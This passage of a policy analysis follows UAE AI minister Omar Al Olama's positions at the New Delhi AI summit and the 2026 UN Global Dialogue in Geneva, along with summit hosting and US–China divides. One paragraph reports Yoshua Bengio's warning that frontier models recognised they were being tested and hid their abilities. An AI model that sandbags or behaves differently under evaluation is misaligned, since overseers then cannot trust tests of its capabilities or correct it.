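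This is sensible for a consumer product, because most of the harm from a bad chatbot is visible and limited, and a regulator who moves in small steps can undo a mistake. It is much less convincing for the two dangers the ministers described in Seoul. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a government that waited for negative effects before restricting it will have acted too late. Agreeing on thresholds beforehand was meant to avoid this. Uranium inspections, which he had proposed as a template in 2023, are also meant to work before a bomb is used.

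He also explained why the UAE prefers to cooperate with technology companies. "For countries of our size, we can't bully large companies," he said, adding that such countries could not risk swinging between extremes to threaten them. In May 2023 he had cited a similar weakness to argue for a global coalition, and acting with others is still the obvious remedy for a country too small to bully anyone. He said the UAE tries to keep its rules compatible with those of other countries, including India and the United States, but compatible rules can still be weak.

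He and Krishnan answered the moderator in turn and did not debate each other. Krishnan took up Al Olama's praise of Modi and said the Trump administration wanted to export American chips and models to its partners. His example was the AI Accelerator Partnership, which the United States and the UAE entered into in May 2025 during President Trump's visit. He called the partnership "kind of the template for many more to come".

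The rest of the summit was much like the panel. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted a non-binding declaration. Leading AI companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages. India's electronics minister expected over $200 billion of investment within two years. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, complained that people had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official outcome. Some policymakers told Nolan that the shift from governance to commerce had started in Paris.

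The UAE's delegation to the summit included Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed Al Nahyan, who met Modi. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the two sides had settled terms for a supercomputer cluster in India, which an Indian state research centre will set up with G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university.

Al Olama talked about uranium and catastrophe in 2023 and about diffusion and quality of life in 2026, but this is weak evidence that his emphasis moved with the summits. Saran chose the topics in New Delhi, and Al Olama had warned against overregulation as early as November 2023, when the summits were still about safety. He also still talks about danger. In October 2026, *عمر العلماء* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, described him as saying that the UAE would not press the brakes on AI and that its position was balanced. Within a week he was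 calling on the major powers to agree on regulating AI in destructive systems, according to *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* (Christou, 2026). He seems to have narrowed his position rather than changed his mind. He still wants global rules for AI in weapons, but is no longer asking for the general oversight he described in May 2023.

### Geneva in 2027 and the UAE in 2028

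During the New Delhi summit, the UAE announced that it would have a larger role in the series. WAM, the state news agency, reported that the country would host the 2028 summit and "co-chair" the 2027 one in Geneva with Switzerland. The WAM story, carried by Aletihad as *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), attributes general remarks about building bridges between nations to Al Olama, but the claim about co-chairing is in the agency's own words.

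Swiss sources confirm that the UAE will host the 2028 summit, but they do not call it co-chair of the Geneva summit. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, said in New Delhi that he looked forward to working with the UAE, as host in 2028 and "as partner for the Geneva summit", according to ThePrint's *Switzerland to host next edition of AI summit* (2026). The Swiss government's press release, *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026), said that two Swiss departments would organise the Geneva summit jointly. In the UAE, Dubai Eye's *UAE to host AI Impact Summit in 2028* reports that the crown prince thanked Parmelin for Switzerland's "partnership interest", which does not amount to a shared chair.

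The claim has some basis. UVEK and EDA explained that there is no formal procedure for choosing hosts, but that the previous, current and next hosts had begun working together as an informal "troika". Britain, the previous host, co-chaired the Seoul summit. In Paris, Modi opened the summit alongside President Macron and announced that India would hold the next one. A future host could therefore expect a prominent role in Geneva, and an Emirati official might reasonably have called that role co-chairing.

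Later announcements give no further support to the claim of a joint chair. In April 2026 Al Olama gave a virtual keynote on national strategy and international partnerships to a forum in Zurich organised by the UAE's embassy. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Third Edition of the Swiss–Emirati AI Forum* (2026) covers the speech without mentioning a joint chair. In August the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts a Swiss department in charge of preparations and Gianotti in charge of coordination. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027 and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Neither Swiss document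 mentions the UAE. "Partner" is the safer description of the UAE's role until a Swiss source confirms a joint chair.

Switzerland and the UAE are partners but also competitors. One reason UVEK and EDA gave for holding a summit was to strengthen Geneva. They said other countries, "especially from the Gulf region", were trying to gain influence over digital governance by attracting international organisations to their own cities. Eight months later, Al Olama said in New Delhi that the UAE could do for AI what Switzerland had done in the Cold War.

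### The partnership with the United States

The comparison with Switzerland has a weakness. Switzerland could host Cold War rivals partly because it belonged to neither side's alliance. G42's one-gigawatt cluster will have American operators, and the UAE's AI industry needs American chips, whose export the US government can block.

In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged countries to build their own capabilities on top of American technology, as Nolan reported. The UAE is the kind of customer this American policy is meant to attract. It would take a considerable risk by leading a campaign for the international inspections that Al Olama once wanted, or for regulations that hold countries accountable, which its Cabinet's policy still proposes.

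The UAE signed the Paris statement alongside China when the United States did not, which is some evidence that it can disagree with Washington. But it signed three months before the partnership, and the statement imposed no obligations. The New Delhi declaration adds no further evidence, because both the United States and China endorsed it.

The partnership could also make the UAE a better host, because an AI summit achieves little without the Americans, and they are more likely to attend one held by a country that buys their chips. India took a similar course when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, during its own summit, and China still endorsed the summit's declaration. A host does not have to be neutral as long as the United States and China both keep attending. It is unclear whether they would agree to anything stricter in the UAE than they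 did in New Delhi.

In September 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *UAE minister* that the American software company Salesforce had lost both of its data centres in the UAE on the first day of a war, and that Al Olama said the country would stop advertising where such sites are. This is an understandable precaution, though satellites can usually pick out the largest ones. But in May 2023 he had wanted governments to be able to see what the others were doing, and a declared list of large data centres would be the natural place to start.

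## The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026

World leaders took up the Advisory Body's first two recommendations, a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. The General Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

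### What the Panel and the Dialogue can do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They review existing research and write one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add thematic briefs. They must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution gives them no right to examine a company's models or data. The Advisory Body had hoped that such a panel could watch for signs that the world needed an AI agency. The Panel can describe those signs, but it can hardly recommend an agency in a non-prescriptive report.

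The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. It is open to all member states, and companies, researchers and civil society also attend. The Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year and a place where states could report serious AI incidents, but the General Assembly settled on one meeting and left out incident reporting. Two co-chairs write a non-binding summary of each meeting. The co-chairs for 2027 must also hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which is the closest either body comes to negotiation. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

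Other officials spoke for the UAE as this took shape. At the Dialogue's launch in New York in September 2025, the foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, presented an AI project with Bhutan and called for "guardrails to mitigate the risks", according to Aletihad's *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance during landmark AI Global Dialogue* (2025). Before the Geneva meeting, the UAE Mission to the UN told the Panel's co-chairs that the country's priorities would include AI for development, safety, and the rights of women, children and people with disabilities. It also welcomed the Panel's inclusion of an Emirati, Tuka AlHanai. The mission's statement does not mention courts, which makes Al Olama's remarks in Geneva more surprising.

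### The Panel's warning and Guterres's demands

The first Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told the delegates that 193 nations were taking part, though the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the number of national delegations as 163.

The Panel presented a preliminary report that its members had written in about six weeks. It had already warned that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt" and could cause catastrophic harm, according to UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*. According to the United Nations' transcript of the first day, *Setting the Scene*, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, told governments that there was still no technical guarantee that AI would follow human instructions or laws. He added that frontier models had recognised that they were being tested and had hidden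 their abilities. Another member said that safety checks depend on "developers' goodwill rather than rigorous third-party auditing". Al Olama's uranium comparison in 2023 concerned the same problem, that outsiders cannot reliably find out what a developer keeps to itself.

Guterres wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify their risks. He also asked for humans to make the decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, more money for poorer countries, and disclosure of AI's environmental costs. His new AI Child Safety Pledge would have companies test any system that children can reach, under independent oversight. Companies would also prevent their systems from generating sexual images of children and connect a child in distress with a human. He added that international law must ban "killer robots", while acknowledging that the Dialogue was about civilian AI.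 The Dialogue cannot impose any of these measures.

### What Al Olama said

Al Olama spoke on 6 July, in a session that gave ministers three minutes each. According to the United Nations transcript, he began with the UAE's success in ports, airlines and AI, then said that for the first time "intelligence is no longer just human". He said that people earn a reputation as merciful or tyrannical through their decisions, and that AI agents can now make decisions too. He argued that humans therefore have a duty to shape the technology to be merciful.

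He then said that history teaches three ways to avoid tyranny. He called the first "separation of power", by which he meant that AI should be open to "the many" and "not just the few". The second was decentralisation, which he gave as the reason the UAE is investing in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America. The third was an independent judiciary, which would let bodies such as the UN influence how AI develops and act as "the custodians of where it takes us". He finished by asking governments to look at the technology with optimism.

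The first two points are weaker than they sound. A company whose model a billion people use has widened access but still holds the power. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who had sat beside him on the New Delhi panel, spoke next and said "access alone is not inclusion". She wanted countries to be able to adapt models, assess risks and influence standards. Similarly, an Emirati data centre in Africa puts computing hardware in more places, but it spreads control only if the host country gets a say in how the hardware is run.

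### Three accounts of one speech

The National confirms all three points but reports that a judiciary "must be formed", which suggests a new institution. That phrase is not in the transcript. *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, goes further, reporting that he called for independent judicial mechanisms "to oversee AI governance across borders". He may have meant that, but the transcript does not show him saying it. The UN warns that the transcript was produced by speech-recognition software and is not an official record. The software could easily have missed a word or two, but it probably did not miss a whole argument.

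WAM's account, in Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026), differs greatly from the transcript. In it he calls for a shift "from regulation to governance of impact and outcomes", and from individual models to "integrated ecosystems" that bring together governments, critical sectors and society. He also promotes a plan to bring AI agents into half of the UAE government's operations within two years. None of this is in the transcript, and WAM leaves out the transcript's passages on tyranny, decentralisation and the judiciary. WAM also says he was representing the UAE's president, but in the transcript the chair introduces him only as a minister, and he conveys no greetings from the president.

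The most likely explanation is that WAM worked from a prepared text. Its story appeared on 9 July but says the Panel "is expected to present its first report during the dialogue", although it had done so three days earlier. Delegations could also submit written statements by email, so the UAE may have filed a longer one. The shift to impact and outcomes is therefore best treated as the UAE's official message, and the mention of the judiciary as something Al Olama said in the room.

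The official message is close to his 2023 advice to govern use cases. That approach, like the gradual restriction he recommended in New Delhi, would come too late for the most dangerous models.

### An independent judiciary

Al Olama devoted one sentence to the judiciary. He did not name a court, say who could bring a case or against whom, or specify what law judges would apply.

If he meant an international court, the UN's main court, the International Court of Justice, already exists. It decides disputes only between states, and only where both have accepted its jurisdiction. It could not hear a case against OpenAI or G42, though it might hear one against the country where a company is based. Such a case would fit the UAE Cabinet's 2024 policy that countries should answer for building harmful AI, which provided no institution to hold them to account. But states would first have to agree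 in a treaty on what counts as a wrong. They would also have to accept the court's authority before they knew who would sue them, and hand over evidence about systems they regard as strategic. A new court with power over companies would require even more of states.

The UAE has itself been reluctant to accept this kind of authority. In May 2025 the court dismissed Sudan's case accusing the UAE of complicity in genocide, which the UAE denied. The judges did not rule on the accusation, because the UAE had opted out of the court's jurisdiction when it joined the Genocide Convention.

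An advisory opinion would be easier to obtain, because the General Assembly could request one by a vote, without the consent of every country concerned. The Assembly could ask the court what obligations states already have to one another over AI, as it did over climate change. The opinion would not be binding, but it could influence national courts and later treaties.

Arbitration would be easier to set up, because companies can take part and the parties choose their own rules. It would work for a dispute between an African government and the Emirati firm that built its data centre, but would do little for people harmed by AI who never signed a contract.

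National courts can already order companies in their jurisdiction to pay or to stop, and El Salvador's vice-president told the Dialogue about rulings in his country on the responsible use of AI. Keeping such courts independent requires no new treaty. But Al Olama himself argued in May 2023 that a country's safeguards do not protect it from AI that goes wrong elsewhere. It is also hard to see how independent courts in each country would make the UN the custodian of AI.

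He may have meant the judiciary as a metaphor for the UN as a fair-minded guardian, rather than proposing an actual court. He was listing traditional defences against tyranny, and he had just used "separation of power" to mean wide access rather than in its constitutional sense. This reading fits his words best, but the metaphor is a poor one. A judge has to be independent of the parties, while the UN's members are governments, including those whose companies build the most powerful models. The Panel's experts are more independent, but they cannot rule on anything.

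Other speakers were more definite. According to the United Nations transcript, Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles "are not enough" and asked for "rules that can be audited, remedies that can be accessed". Luxembourg's prime minister, who had just raised military AI, said states should be ready to make binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short. Both leaders might be allies for Al Olama if he wants a real court.

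### The United States and China

The United States would probably not be one of them. In a Security Council statement the day before the Dialogue's launch, it rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and it stayed away from the launch, as CSIS reported. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the Panel's members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* quotes an American diplomat who called the Panel "a significant overreach" and said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. A week later, in New Delhi, the White House's Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

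The United States sent a White House senior adviser to Geneva rather than a minister. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that she spoke about adoption and economic growth. It also cites the Panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Without American consent, a court or an inspectorate would have no access to most of that computing power.

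China sent its industry minister, who supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and said every country had an equal right to develop it. He also promoted Chinese open-source models. CSIS sees self-interest in China's support for the UN, because rules made by international consensus would dilute American influence. China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to establish the organization, although some experts at their forum thought it was mostly for show.

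In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. This is roughly the conversation between rivals that Al Olama had been recommending since 2024 with his Cold War comparison. But the two powers arranged it between themselves, which weakens his case that the world needs a convener such as the UAE. The dialogue also leaves out the smaller countries he wanted to include.

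### What the meeting achieved

More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. On 8 September the two co-chairs released their account of the meeting. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" in that account: AI holds promise if governments weigh the risks, wide gaps between countries persist, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to these points. The list does not include a judiciary.

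The experts whom Tanner and colleagues brought together afterwards were mildly positive. More than one thought that governments in the global South had their first real chance to shape the direction of AI governance, though others found the discussion abstract. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Al Olama began his own list with access, so his priorities were similar to those of his fellow ministers.

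*Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the process cannot constrain the United States or China but can help other countries make their rules compatible. It endorses a Costa Rican suggestion to agree by 2027 on basics such as shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. The suggestion is modest but useful, because comparable incident reports would restore part of what the General Assembly left out of the Advisory Body's plan, and even a court would need an agreed way to describe what had gone wrong.

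According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the main difficulty is that having every country present gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement harder. The Dialogue next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The General Assembly can then decide whether to continue it when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. In November, Guterres again called for an international framework and independent oversight, according to Al Bayan, but he will have left office before that review. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that keeping up the momentum will be a key task for his successor.

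### Al Olama since Geneva

Al Olama does not appear to have mentioned the judiciary again in public. His main statement on global rules since July is his October call, reported by Christou, for rules on AI in destructive systems. The Global Dialogue cannot take up that call because its mandate excludes military AI. A separate UN forum covers part of the problem. Hickok and colleagues note that a group of government experts is discussing a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons under an existing treaty on conventional weapons.
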